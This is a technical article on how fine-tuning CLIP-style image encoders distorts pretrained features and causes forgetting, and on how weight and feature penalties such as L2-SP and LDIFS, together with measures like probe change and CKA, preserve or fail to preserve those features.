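# Keeping fine-tuned models close to their pretrained features: what the penalties preserve and where they fail

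## What fine-tuning changes in a pretrained encoder

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large dataset and training it further on a smaller one for a particular task. It takes far less computation than training from scratch and usually gives high accuracy on the task, but it also tends to reduce accuracy on other tasks and other kinds of images. A model fine-tuned on satellite photographs can lose much of its ability to recognise animals and furniture, and one fine-tuned on ordinary photographs can get worse at recognising paintings of the same objects. Some remedies add a penalty to the training loss (the number that training reduces) that grows as the network moves away from its pretrained state. How well such a penalty works depends on how fine-tuning changes the network.

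An image classifier has two parts. The *encoder* turns an image into a vector of numbers, called the image's *features*; the word also covers the vectors produced by the encoder's earlier layers. The *head* is a small classifier, usually a single linear layer, that computes the answer from the features. There are two standard ways to use a pretrained encoder for a new task. A *linear probe* keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a linear head. *Full fine-tuning* trains the head and encoder together, starting from the pretrained weights. The probe leaves the encoder's other abilities intact, but it can only use what the features already contain, which also makes it a convenient test of what they contain. Full fine-tuning can reshape the features to suit the task, which accounts for its accuracy and for much of the damage it does to the encoder's other abilities.

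### CLIP before and after

The running example here is CLIP, an image-text model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder and text encoder map pictures and sentences into the same vector space. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs (32,768 in practice). It raises the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

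This gives a classifier without any training on the task. The text encoder converts a phrase containing each class name, such as "A photo of a dog", into a vector. These vectors serve as the weights of a linear head, which predicts the class whose vector best matches the image's features. The accuracy of this classifier is called *zero-shot accuracy*. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

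Fine-tuning can sharply reduce a model's zero-shot accuracy on other datasets. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at four learning rates. Before fine-tuning, its zero-shot accuracy was 60.22% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred everyday classes. That accuracy averaged 11.28% after training on EuroSAT, a satellite-image dataset, and 8.54% after training on breeds of cats and dogs. Some of the drop may come from misalignment between the image and text encoders rather than from lost image features, because Xia trained only the image encoder. Probe change, the difference in linear-probe accuracy before and after fine-tuning, separates these two possibilities.

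Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself when the images change in kind but the classes stay the same. This change is called *distribution shift*; test images of the same kind as the training data are *in distribution*. In a comparison in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 77.60% to 65.60%. The average over three shifted test sets fell only from 62.60% to 60.43%, but it understates the loss on two of them because it includes ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates the original ImageNet and on which accuracy rose by almost nine points.

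Some of the accuracy lost under distribution shift comes from the head rather than the encoder. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear head to CLIP's frozen features using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, even though the features had not changed. A penalty on the encoder cannot prevent a drop caused by fitting the head to one kind of image.

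### Forgetting, and why it is hard to pin down

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the older name for the general problem that a network's performance on an earlier task drops sharply when it trains on a new one. Forgetting is easy to measure when there is only one earlier task. For example, researchers can train an ImageNet classifier on something else and then test it on ImageNet again.

There is no such test for a model like CLIP. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that nobody has a list of what the model knew. The model learned from hundreds of millions of examples without a fixed set of classes, and outsiders often cannot access the data. They use the term "concept forgetting" for the loss of ability to recognise things outside the fine-tuning task, and admit that the conceptual novelty is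 slight. The measurement does change, because it has to rely on stand-in datasets that somebody chooses.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting exactly, as a change in the model's outputs on prior data. This definition is usable whenever the prior data are available. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pretrained small language models on an open corpus so that forgetting could be measured directly from the loss on held-out pretraining text. People who use someone else's model rarely have its pretraining data, and even a good substitute can mislead. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), models with extra training in a specialised domain seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the questions came in chat format, largely because they replied in code that made the answer hard to find. The same models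 showed much less forgetting when the prompt included a few worked examples.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

The best-known account of the damage under shift comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analyse about the simplest network that has both an encoder and a head. The input is a vector x, the encoder is a matrix B, the features are Bx, and the head is a vector v, so the output is vᵀBx. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the correct outputs in a vector Y. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is then

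2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

The last factor, X, determines the directions along which the features can change. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0 and no gradient step changes Bu. Along directions that the training data do contain, the features change by an amount that depends on the head. A random head must change a lot before it fits the task, and because the two train together, the encoder changes a lot too. The trained head fits these changed features, but a shifted input also has components along directions like u, where the features stayed the same and the head no longer fits.

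Kumar and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of this, which we can work through with numbers. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained encoder computes the single feature x₁ + x₂. A head of 2 then gives the right answer everywhere. Now let every training input have x₂ = 0. A linear probe learns a head of 2 and is correct on all inputs, including those with nonzero x₂. Full fine-tuning from a head of zero instead increases the head and the encoder's weight on x₁ together. Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps the difference of their squares constant, and they converge to about 1.25 and 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model is correct on the training inputs. But the encoder's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

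The harm therefore comes from updating some features while leaving others unchanged. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* defines distortion as a failure to update features orthogonal to the in-distribution data. The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a lower bound on the error outside the span of the training data. The bound increases with the distance between the initial head and the ideal one, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help.

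Their experiments cover ten distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning reached 85.1% accuracy in distribution and 59.3% under shift, while a linear probe reached 82.9% and 66.2%. Most of the seven-point gap under shift comes from three of the ten test sets (DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A), all used to test CLIP encoders. Fine-tuning did better than the linear probe on CIFAR-10.1, by 92.3% to 82.7%, where the shift was tiny because the test set closely copies CIFAR-10's. It also did better under shift when the researchers used an encoder with weaker features. The theory implies both exceptions because it assumes good features and a large shift.

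The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the linear model, fine-tuning does not change features at all in directions the training data does not cover. In a real network fine-tuned on Living-17, an animal-recognition dataset, the features of in-distribution images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference has the predicted sign but is small, and on one satellite dataset the features of shifted images moved further than those of in-distribution images. The linear argument probably explains part of what happens in deep networks, but not all of it.

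### Training the head first

If a bad initial head causes the problem, starting from a good one should prevent it. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT, which trains a linear probe to convergence, then unfreezes the encoder and fine-tunes the whole model. The probing step adds very little compute. In the idealised case of perfect features, the probed head already fits the training data, so the gradients for the head and encoder are both zero and neither changes. In the experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% in distribution and 68.9% under shift, about one point and ten points higher than plain fine-tuning, respectively. On Living-17, the features moved nearly twenty times less than they did with plain fine-tuning.

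Li and Hoiem (2016) had already used this "warm-up" in *Learning without Forgetting*, where they adapted an ImageNet classifier to identify bird species. Plain fine-tuning left the network with 42.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 59.8% on the birds. Training the new head first gave 50.9% on ImageNet but 57.0% on the birds.

LP-FT, which trains the head before unfreezing the encoder, can still distort pretrained features when a task requires a new one. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study this case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. During the probing stage, the head cannot use the missing feature, so it compensates by putting the wrong weights on the old ones. Once the encoder unfreezes, those weights have to change again, which distorts the old features. In their simulation, with twenty old features and one new one, LP-FT delayed the distortion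 but ended up about as distorted as full fine-tuning. Distortion stayed low when the head learned much faster than the encoder, or when a penalty limited movement of the encoder's weights.

Kumar and colleagues had tested versions of both methods, and LP-FT beat them. On shifted Living-17 images, plain fine-tuning scored 77.7%, fine-tuning with a weight penalty 80.0%, fine-tuning with a tenfold learning rate for the head 80.4%, and LP-FT 82.6%. The two results need not conflict. The Living-17 encoder was pretrained on unlabelled images from ImageNet, which is also the source of the Living-17 images, and a linear probe on it already reached 96.5% in distribution, so the features had little room to improve. Boursier and Flammarion designed their task so that the pretrained features were incomplete. They acknowledge that their setting also favours the penalty, because the correct solution leaves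 the old features unchanged. The penalty could hurt performance on a task that needs small changes to those features.

### Adding a penalty

Training the head first only changes where fine-tuning starts. A penalty acts at every step. The general form is

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where the task loss rewards success on the new task, the penalty measures how far the current model has moved from a reference model, or *teacher* (in the simplest case the untouched pretrained network), and the *penalty strength* λ sets the exchange rate between them. With λ at zero this is ordinary fine-tuning.

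The methods differ in what they compare between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. A weight penalty, such as L2-SP, compares their weights. A feature penalty, such as Mukhoti and colleagues' LDIFS, compares their features for the same input. An output penalty compares their final predictions, so the features can change as long as the predictions don't. A penalty can also compare relations between examples, for instance by checking that images whose features were close together before fine-tuning are still close together afterward.

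Output matching and feature matching as defences against forgetting both date from 2016. Li and Hoiem first ran every new-task image through the original network and recorded its predictions for the old classes. A picture of a warbler, for example, got a probability for each of the thousand ImageNet categories. They then added a head for the new task and trained the whole network to get the new labels right while reproducing the recorded predictions. Training required no old images. On the bird task, without the warm-up, this gave 53.5% on ImageNet and 59.9% on the birds, compared with 42.5% and 59.8% for plain fine-tuning. Matching the old predictions therefore didn't reduce accuracy on the new task, and it preserved more ImageNet accuracy than the warm-up had.

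In *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016) froze the old head to keep its decision boundaries fixed. They also penalized half the squared distance between the old and new networks' features at the top hidden layer. Their original network read handwritten digits (MNIST) with 99.32% accuracy, which fell to 59.93% after ordinary transfer to photographed house numbers (SVHN). With the penalty, accuracy was 97.37% on MNIST and 83.79% on SVHN, compared with 87.83% on SVHN without it. A weaker penalty recovered nearly all of the SVHN accuracy but preserved less of the MNIST accuracy.

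Both methods use the new data as a substitute for the old. Jung and colleagues want the old and new networks to agree on the old data but, having none, enforce agreement on the new data. Li and Hoiem tested this substitution in a case they expected to be hard, training their ImageNet network to read handwritten digits. Pictures of digits contain very little that would show whether a network can still recognise a dog. Even with output matching, ImageNet accuracy fell by about seven points, whereas training on the old and new images together kept it almost intact.

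## Measuring what a fine-tuned encoder has forgotten

Before anyone can say that a penalty prevents forgetting, they need a way to measure forgetting. Mukhoti and colleagues use the *probe change*, written ΔLP. Pick a dataset D that played no part in the fine-tuning. Train one linear probe for D on the pretrained encoder's features and another on the fine-tuned encoder's features. Then

ΔLP(D) = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before.

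A negative value means forgetting on D. A positive value means that training on something else made the features more useful for D.

Zero-shot accuracy, which looks like the easier choice, also falls when the image features still separate the classes but no longer match the text vectors. Suppose cats have features near (1, 0), dogs have features near (0, 1), and the text vectors for "cat" and "dog" point in the same two directions. If fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates of every image's features, the zero-shot classifier will label every cat a dog and every dog a cat. The cats and dogs are still as far apart as before, so a new linear head separates them perfectly and ΔLP is zero, even though zero-shot accuracy has fallen by 100 points.

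In this example, the model no longer works at all for someone who uses it by typing in class names. A new head would fix this, but the user would need labelled examples of cats and dogs and would have to know that something needs fixing. ΔLP measures whether the information is still in the encoder, not whether the model still works as it stands.

### What fine-tuning costs without a penalty

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten datasets with six methods, two of which use a weight penalty. The other four are ordinary fine-tuning, with a head that starts from the text vectors; LP-FT, which trains the head first; and two versions of FLYP ("fine-tune like you pretrain"), which trains the image and text encoders together. One version keeps CLIP's original image-text loss, and the other uses a standard cross-entropy classification loss. The table gives the average ΔLP of these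 four methods over the datasets that the model did not train on and, for ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Task accuracy, ordinary | ΔLP, ordinary | ΔLP, LP-FT | ΔLP, FLYP | ΔLP, FLYP with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (196 car models) | 83.48 | −1.56 | −0.63 | −0.01 | −1.67 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 97.73 | −1.60 | −0.81 | −3.35 | −1.17 |
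| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 88.60 | −0.96 | −0.11 | −1.16 | −0.50 |
| DTD (textures) | 77.18 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −4.92 | −3.44 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.76 | −5.72 | −3.75 | −6.70 | −5.44 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.52 | −5.90 | −0.94 | −8.50 | −3.76 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.67 | −8.76 | −6.02 | −8.64 | −7.53 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 95.76 | −3.79 | −2.27 | −5.42 | −3.32 |
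| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.30 | −11.12 | −8.73 | −10.74 | −10.40 |
| ImageNet | 82.02 | −1.26 | −0.87 | −1.60 | −1.39 |

All forty averages are negative. The losses are small after fine-tuning on broad collections of photographs and large after fine-tuning on digits, which look very little like most of CLIP's pretraining images.

In the EuroSAT run, a probe on the untouched encoder classified 95.56% of the test images correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 98.76%, removing nearly three quarters of the remaining errors. Judged only by its task score, the run was a success, but probe accuracy fell by 9.78 points on CIFAR-100, 8.39 on traffic signs, 7.85 on cars, 5.85 on textures, 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 5.12 on house numbers. The smallest losses were 2.16 points on RESISC45, which also consists of overhead images, and 1.32 on MNIST, which is easy for almost any encoder.

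Zero-shot accuracy on the same eight datasets fell much further, by 14.9 points on average. On CIFAR-100 it fell by 24.64 points, so a new head would recover a good part of that loss, but far from all of it. The largest zero-shot drop was 28.44 points on RESISC45, where probe accuracy had barely changed. The features of RESISC45's aerial scenes probably moved a long way towards the names of EuroSAT's ten classes, because the scenes resemble EuroSAT images, but stayed easy to tell apart from one another.

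The SVHN run shows the opposite case. After training on house numbers, zero-shot accuracy on MNIST rose by 38 points, while ΔLP was zero. A probe on the pretrained features already classified 98.6% of the handwritten digits correctly, so ΔLP had almost no room to rise. The run's mean of −11.12 also obscures differences between datasets, including a loss of 24.14 points on CIFAR-100 and a small gain on traffic signs. Someone who tested the model only on digits and traffic signs would have concluded that it had forgotten nothing.

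### How far the features have moved

Probes need labelled data and a new classifier for every dataset. Measures of drift take less work because they compare the features that two encoders give to the same images, and most need no labels. But features can change a lot without losing any information.

Suppose four images from four different classes have pretrained features (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a head classifies all four correctly. Fine-tuning could then swap the two coordinates, multiply the second coordinate by ten, or set the second coordinate to zero. Only the last change destroys information, because it gives the second and fourth images identical features, so no head can tell them apart.

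*Mean squared feature distance*, the simplest measure, is the squared length of the difference between an image's old and new feature vectors, averaged over the images. The swap moves every image from one axis to the other, a squared distance of 2, so the mean is 2. Mukhoti and colleagues compute this over several layers at once, after scaling each layer's features to length one so that uniform growth does not count as movement. The measure ignores direction, so it gives a move that merges two classes the same value as any other move of the same length.

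*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, looks at the relations between images rather than their positions. Subtract the average feature vector, separately for each encoder. Then take the dot product of every pair of images, which gives one square table of similarities per encoder, K for the old and L for the new. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

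CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA equals 1 when the two encoders' similarity tables match up to a constant factor. *POUR* (2025) proves that rotating all the features or enlarging them uniformly leaves CKA at 1, so it cannot detect when such a change breaks their match with the old head or the text encoder. CKA does change when the features are stretched in one direction, even though a new head could undo the stretch. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that CKA also fell as shifts grew, although the classes stayed linearly separable. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a local variant that counts only pairs of images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both encoders.

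*Optimal transport dataset distance* (OTDD) compares the two clouds of features as wholes. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi devised it in 2020 to compare datasets, and Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, apply it to fine-tuning. They split each class into clusters of similar features, once for the old encoder and once for the new, and treat each cluster as a label. The distance between two labels is the cheapest way of moving one cluster's points onto the other's (a Wasserstein distance). Matching an old point to a new one then costs

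(point distance^p + label distance^p)^(1/p),

and OTDD comes from the cheapest matching of the whole old cloud to the whole new one. Nothing forces this matching to pair an image with itself, so OTDD ignores which image ended up where. The swap puts the four points back on the same four places, and the distance is zero.

Here are all three changes, with p = 2 and each image as its own cluster for OTDD.

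| Change to the features | Old head correct | Best new head correct | Mean squared distance | CKA | OTDD, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the coordinates | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Multiply the second by ten | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 40.5 | 0.71 | 81 |
| Set the second to zero | 2 of 4, two tied | 3 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

The destructive change has the smallest feature distance of the three. CKA cannot distinguish it from a harmless stretch, and OTDD ranks it far below the stretch. These are extreme cases, and the measures are somewhat informative in real fine-tuning. Mukhoti and colleagues found that methods whose features moved further generally forgot more, and Huang and colleagues found that OTDD tracked forgetting more closely than feature distance did.

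Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025) propose a measure that handles the tiny case correctly in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*. They find the linear map that best maps the new features back to the old ones, then report the largest remaining distance for any image. This distance is 0 for the swap and the stretch, and 1 for the deletion. When it is small, a probe on the new features can do about as well as one on the old features, because the probe can incorporate the linear map. A large distance is harder to interpret, since the lost direction may not matter for any class of interest.

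Trained networks also show a gap between drift and loss. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used CKA to study networks that learned some of CIFAR-10's classes and then the others. In the last block of a ResNet, a common type of image network, CKA between the features before and after the second task was only 0.22, which looks like near-total loss. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari, Asadi and colleagues repeated the training and fitted probes. Probe accuracy on the first task fell only 5.7 points in that block, from 85.8% to 80.1%. One block earlier, CKA was 0.31 and accuracy fell 1.1 points. It fell by about the same amount in the block before that, where CKA was 0.78. In VGG, a different network, accuracy fell 6.1 points in a block with a CKA of 0.66, slightly more than in the ResNet block with a CKA of 0.22.

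The comparison is a little imprecise, because Davari and colleagues copied the CKA values from the earlier paper instead of computing them on their own networks. I doubt that this explains such large differences. CKA also doesn't show whether a change helps or hurts the old task, and the first two ResNet blocks became slightly more useful for it.

### Forgetting that a new head repairs

In the same ResNet, first-task accuracy through the original head fell from about 85% to 63.6%, a drop of more than 21 points, while the probe's accuracy fell by less than 6. Most of the accuracy lost through the original head was therefore due to the head no longer fitting the features.

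Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the drop in the network's own accuracy *shallow forgetting* and the drop in probe accuracy *deep forgetting*. They studied replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. A small store kept the old classes separable, but keeping the head accurate took a much larger one. When few examples are stored, many different heads classify all of them correctly, but most of those heads are inaccurate on the old data as a whole.

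In a more extreme case, Trivedi and Melwani (2026, *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*) trained a small ResNet from scratch on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first group fell from 54.8% to zero. They then froze the encoder and trained only a new head on the first group, which brought accuracy back to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original. Probes on the first three of the network's four blocks were as accurate as before or slightly more accurate, and almost all the loss was in the last block. They conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access what the network learned, rather than an erasure of it.

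That goes further than the evidence. A probe trains on the old task's labels, so some of its accuracy is new learning. After all ten tasks in their experiment, a probe on the first block reached 66.7%, better than the whole network had ever done on those classes. General-purpose early features are evidently enough to learn much of this task afresh. Van de Ven and colleagues had already cautioned against treating a successful probe as proof that knowledge survived, a warning Trivedi and Melwani repeat. ΔLP is less affected by this problem because it subtracts the accuracy a probe could reach on the pretrained features, but a ΔLP of zero still means only that a probe can learn the task as well as before.

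Lanzillotta and colleagues report negligible deep forgetting in pretrained models, even with very little replay, while Mukhoti and colleagues measured losses of up to 24 points on a single dataset. Two differences between the experiments could explain this apparent conflict. The models in the first study kept training on some old examples, and their tasks were different groups of classes from one dataset, so training on a new group still used similar features. Fine-tuning a CLIP model only on house numbers provides neither the old examples nor the overlap in features.

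### When the measure changes the ranking

The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank the methods differently. In the benchmark of Mukhoti and colleagues, LP-FT forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning after training on MNIST when forgetting is measured by ΔLP (−6.02 against −8.76). It forgets more when measured by zero-shot accuracy on the same eight datasets, losing an average of 35.1 points against 28.8. The starting head is probably the reason. Ordinary fine-tuning in this benchmark starts from the text vectors, so the features initially adapt to a head that agrees with the text encoder, while LP-FT's features adapt to a head fitted to the training images.

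After training on cars, FLYP has the best ΔLP of the four methods without a penalty (−0.01, against −0.63 for LP-FT), but LP-FT loses less zero-shot accuracy (3.2 points, against 4.4 for FLYP). This second reversal is small enough to be noise. Each entry in the benchmark comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

Davari and colleagues found a larger reversal with Li and Hoiem's output matching. They trained a ResNet on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in the "online" setting, where training passes over the data once. At the end, accuracy on the first group was 13.4% with output matching and 12.2% with plain fine-tuning. But probes on the two encoders reached 29.5% with output matching and 39.8% with plain fine-tuning. With ordinary repeated training, output matching was ahead on both measures, by 15.4 points in the model's own accuracy and 5.3 points in probe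 accuracy.

The choice of measure can also change conclusions about model size. In the repeated-training experiment, making the plainly fine-tuned network four times as wide raised its final accuracy on the first group by 0.4 points and its probe accuracy by 5.7 points. Final accuracy alone would suggest that width does not reduce forgetting.

### What to measure

Four measurements are enough to judge a penalty. One must be the score on the fine-tuning task, because a penalty strong enough to freeze the encoder would get a perfect ΔLP of zero. In a mild case of this from Davari and colleagues, the strongest weight penalty preserved ImageNet accuracy best but reached only 42.1% on indoor scenes, compared with 56.9% for plain fine-tuning.

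The next measurement is ΔLP on several datasets unrelated to the task, reported for each dataset as well as on average, because the mean depends heavily on which datasets are chosen. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, they left out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes overlap with ImageNet's, and the mean ΔLP over the remaining seven datasets was −1.26. Elsewhere in the paper they report the same model on five of those seven, leaving out cars and MNIST, and the mean is −3.02. Both figures are correct, but a penalty that closed the gap would look far more impressive if the gap were three points instead of one.

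Zero-shot accuracy on the same datasets measures the forgetting that matters to people who will keep using class names as the classifier. It can't be measured for an encoder without a paired text encoder, so ΔLP has to suffice there.

The last measurement is accuracy on shifted versions of the task's own data, which can fall without the other three detecting it. *The Geometry of Robustness* found a large drop on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning on ImageNet, although the average ΔLP for the same kind of fine-tuning is only −1.26. This test should use the head that came out of fine-tuning, because a new probe trained on the shifted images would recover some of the lost accuracy and understate the drop.

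## Penalising movement of the weights or of the features

A penalty that keeps a model near its pretrained state needs a definition of "near", such as distance between weights or distance between features. A model that is close by one of these measures may be far away by the other.

### The two losses

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed the standard weight penalty, L2-SP, where "SP" stands for "starting point":

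total loss = task loss + (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖v‖².

Here w contains the weights that the new network shares with the pretrained one, w⁰ contains their pretrained values, and v contains the weights of the new head. The head has no pretrained values, so its penalty term pulls v towards zero.

L2-SP replaces ordinary weight decay, (α/2)‖w‖², which pulls every weight towards zero. That pull is sensible for a network that starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning it moves the network away from what it has learned. Li and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on new tasks with few training images, not to protect performance on old ones. Every penalty they tried that used the pretrained weights as its reference did better than weight decay. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that adding weight decay during fine-tuning increased forgetting in a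 network that reconstructs images.

L2-SP penalises changes to all weights equally. Li and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies each squared difference by the weight's estimated Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the pretrained network's predictions depend on that weight. This penalises changes to important weights more, but the estimate needs images from the original training set, which people who fine-tune CLIP usually don't have. Mukhoti and colleagues apply the unweighted version to the image encoder only, with the penalty λ‖θ − θ⁰‖², where θ denotes the encoder's weights.

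Their own method, LDIFS (short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space"), compares features instead:

total loss = task loss + λ × (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ⁰(xᵢ)‖².

The xᵢ are the N fine-tuning images, Φ(x) is the current encoder's feature vector for an image x, and Φ⁰(x) is the original pretrained encoder's. These vectors contain much more than the encoder's final output. CLIP ViT-B/32 is a transformer that cuts an image into 49 patches and processes 50 vectors in parallel, one for each patch and one for the whole image. Mukhoti and colleagues read out all 50 vectors at five evenly spaced points in the network. Each vector has 768 numbers, so each point gives a combined vector of 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers, which they scale to length one. They then join the five combined vectors into one of 192,000 numbers per image.

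The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty for one image is therefore

2 × Σₗ (1 − cosine between the old and new features at point l),

with l running over the five points. It is 0 when all five directions match and can never exceed 20. L2-SP, which sums over tens of millions of weights, has no such limit. L2-SP is cheaper to compute, because it needs only a stored copy of the weights, while LDIFS also has to run the training images through the frozen encoder.

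### Why distant weights can give the same features

A hidden unit can multiply its input by a, set negative results to zero, and multiply what is left by b. Such a unit computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the squared distance between the two settings is 9² + 0.9² = 81.81. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections also leaves the network's function unchanged, however different their weights are. Conversely, increasing a from 1 to 1.1 while b stays at 1 adds only 0.01 to the squared distance but raises the output for an input of 100 by 10.

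Real networks show a milder form of this disagreement. *Least but not Last* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning different principal components of a model's weight matrices. The choice of components had a larger effect on how far the layers' outputs moved than on how far the weights moved. Mukhoti and colleagues found that, in CLIP models fine-tuned on EuroSAT, LDIFS let the weights move further than L2-SP did but kept the features closer to the pretrained ones than any other method did.

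Feature distance also has problems. Huang and colleagues point out that a penalty like LDIFS assumes that the distance between two models' features indicates how similar their encoded concepts are. The coordinate swap in the four-image example breaks this assumption. LDIFS can also penalise internal changes that don't affect the output. If one of the five points where LDIFS compares features falls between the rescaled unit above and the division by ten, the features at that point change direction while the network's output stays the same.

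### What each penalty keeps in a linear model

With linear encoders, the difference between the penalties can be worked out exactly. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, study an image encoder that is a single matrix W with pretrained value W⁰. The training images are the columns of a matrix X, and a frozen text encoder supplies the target vectors, the columns of Y. The task loss is ½‖WX − Y‖². Gradient descent from W⁰ then reaches the following solutions:

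| Penalty | Solution |
|---|---|
| None | W = W⁰(I − P) + W* |
| Weights: (λ/2)‖W − W⁰‖² | W = (YXᵀ + λW⁰)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ |
| Features: (λ/2)‖WX − W⁰X‖² | W = W⁰(I − P) + [λ/(1+λ)]W⁰P + [1/(1+λ)]W* |

P projects onto the span of the training images. W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺ is the smallest of the matrices that best fit the task, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse.

Now take one direction u in which the training images vary, chosen as an eigenvector, so that XXᵀu = su. If the images are centred and the losses on them are averages rather than sums, s is the variance of the images along u. Since W*u = YXᵀu/s, we can replace YXᵀu in the weight penalty's solution by sW*u. This gives

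Wu = [λ/(s + λ)]W⁰u + [s/(s + λ)]W*u.

The feature penalty's solution gives

Wu = [λ/(1 + λ)]W⁰u + [1/(1 + λ)]W*u.

Under either penalty, the way the fine-tuned encoder maps a given input direction is a mixture of what the pretrained encoder did with it and what the task requires. With the weight penalty, more of the pretrained map survives along directions in which the images vary little, because the task loss is weaker there while the penalty is equally strong in every direction. With the feature penalty, the share that survives does not depend on the variance. A change along a low-variance direction barely affects the features of the training images, so the penalty weakens there by the same factor as the task loss.

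Suppose λ = 1 and the training images have variance 9 along one direction and 0.25 along another. The weight penalty keeps 1/(9 + 1) = 10% of the pretrained map along the first and 1/(0.25 + 1) = 80% along the second. The feature penalty keeps 50% along both.

Comparing the penalties at equal λ would be wrong, however. The effect of λ in the weight penalty depends on its size relative to the variance s, so doubling all the inputs quadruples s and weakens the penalty at the same λ. In the feature penalty, λ is a pure ratio, so rescaling the inputs does not change its effect. The weight penalty needs λ = 9 to keep 50% along the first direction, and it then keeps 97% along the second.

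It is fairer to compare the two penalties at the same task error. Suppose the task requires a change of length one along each direction, and later images vary along the same two directions. The table shows the average squared distance that the later images' features move in two cases. In the first, the later images have the same variances as the fine-tuning images. In the second, the variances are swapped, so the later images vary most where the fine-tuning images varied least.

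| Penalty | Kept (variance 9) | Kept (variance 0.25) | Extra squared task error | Movement, same variances | Movement, exchanged variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| Weights, λ = 1 | 10% | 80% | 0.25 | 7.30 | 0.56 |
| Features, λ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Features, λ = 0.197 | 16% | 16% | 0.25 | 6.46 | 6.46 |

At λ = 1 the feature penalty looks far better than the weight penalty on familiar images, but its extra task error is nine times as large. When the errors are equal, its advantage on familiar images is small (6.46 against 7.30), and on the other images it lets the features move more than eleven times as far as the weight penalty does. The linear model therefore predicts that a feature penalty will protect the features poorly when the fine-tuning images vary little and later images vary a lot. Fine-tuning on house numbers should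 be a hard case, because pictures of digits vary little in the ways that distinguish one animal from another.

### Directions that the data do not contain

If the training images have no component along u, then Xᵀu = 0, so Pu = 0 and W*u = 0. The solutions without a penalty and with the feature penalty both reduce to Wu = W⁰u. For the weight penalty, YXᵀu = 0 and (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹u = u/λ, so Wu = λW⁰u/λ = W⁰u as well. Plain gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged along such directions, and neither penalty alters this.

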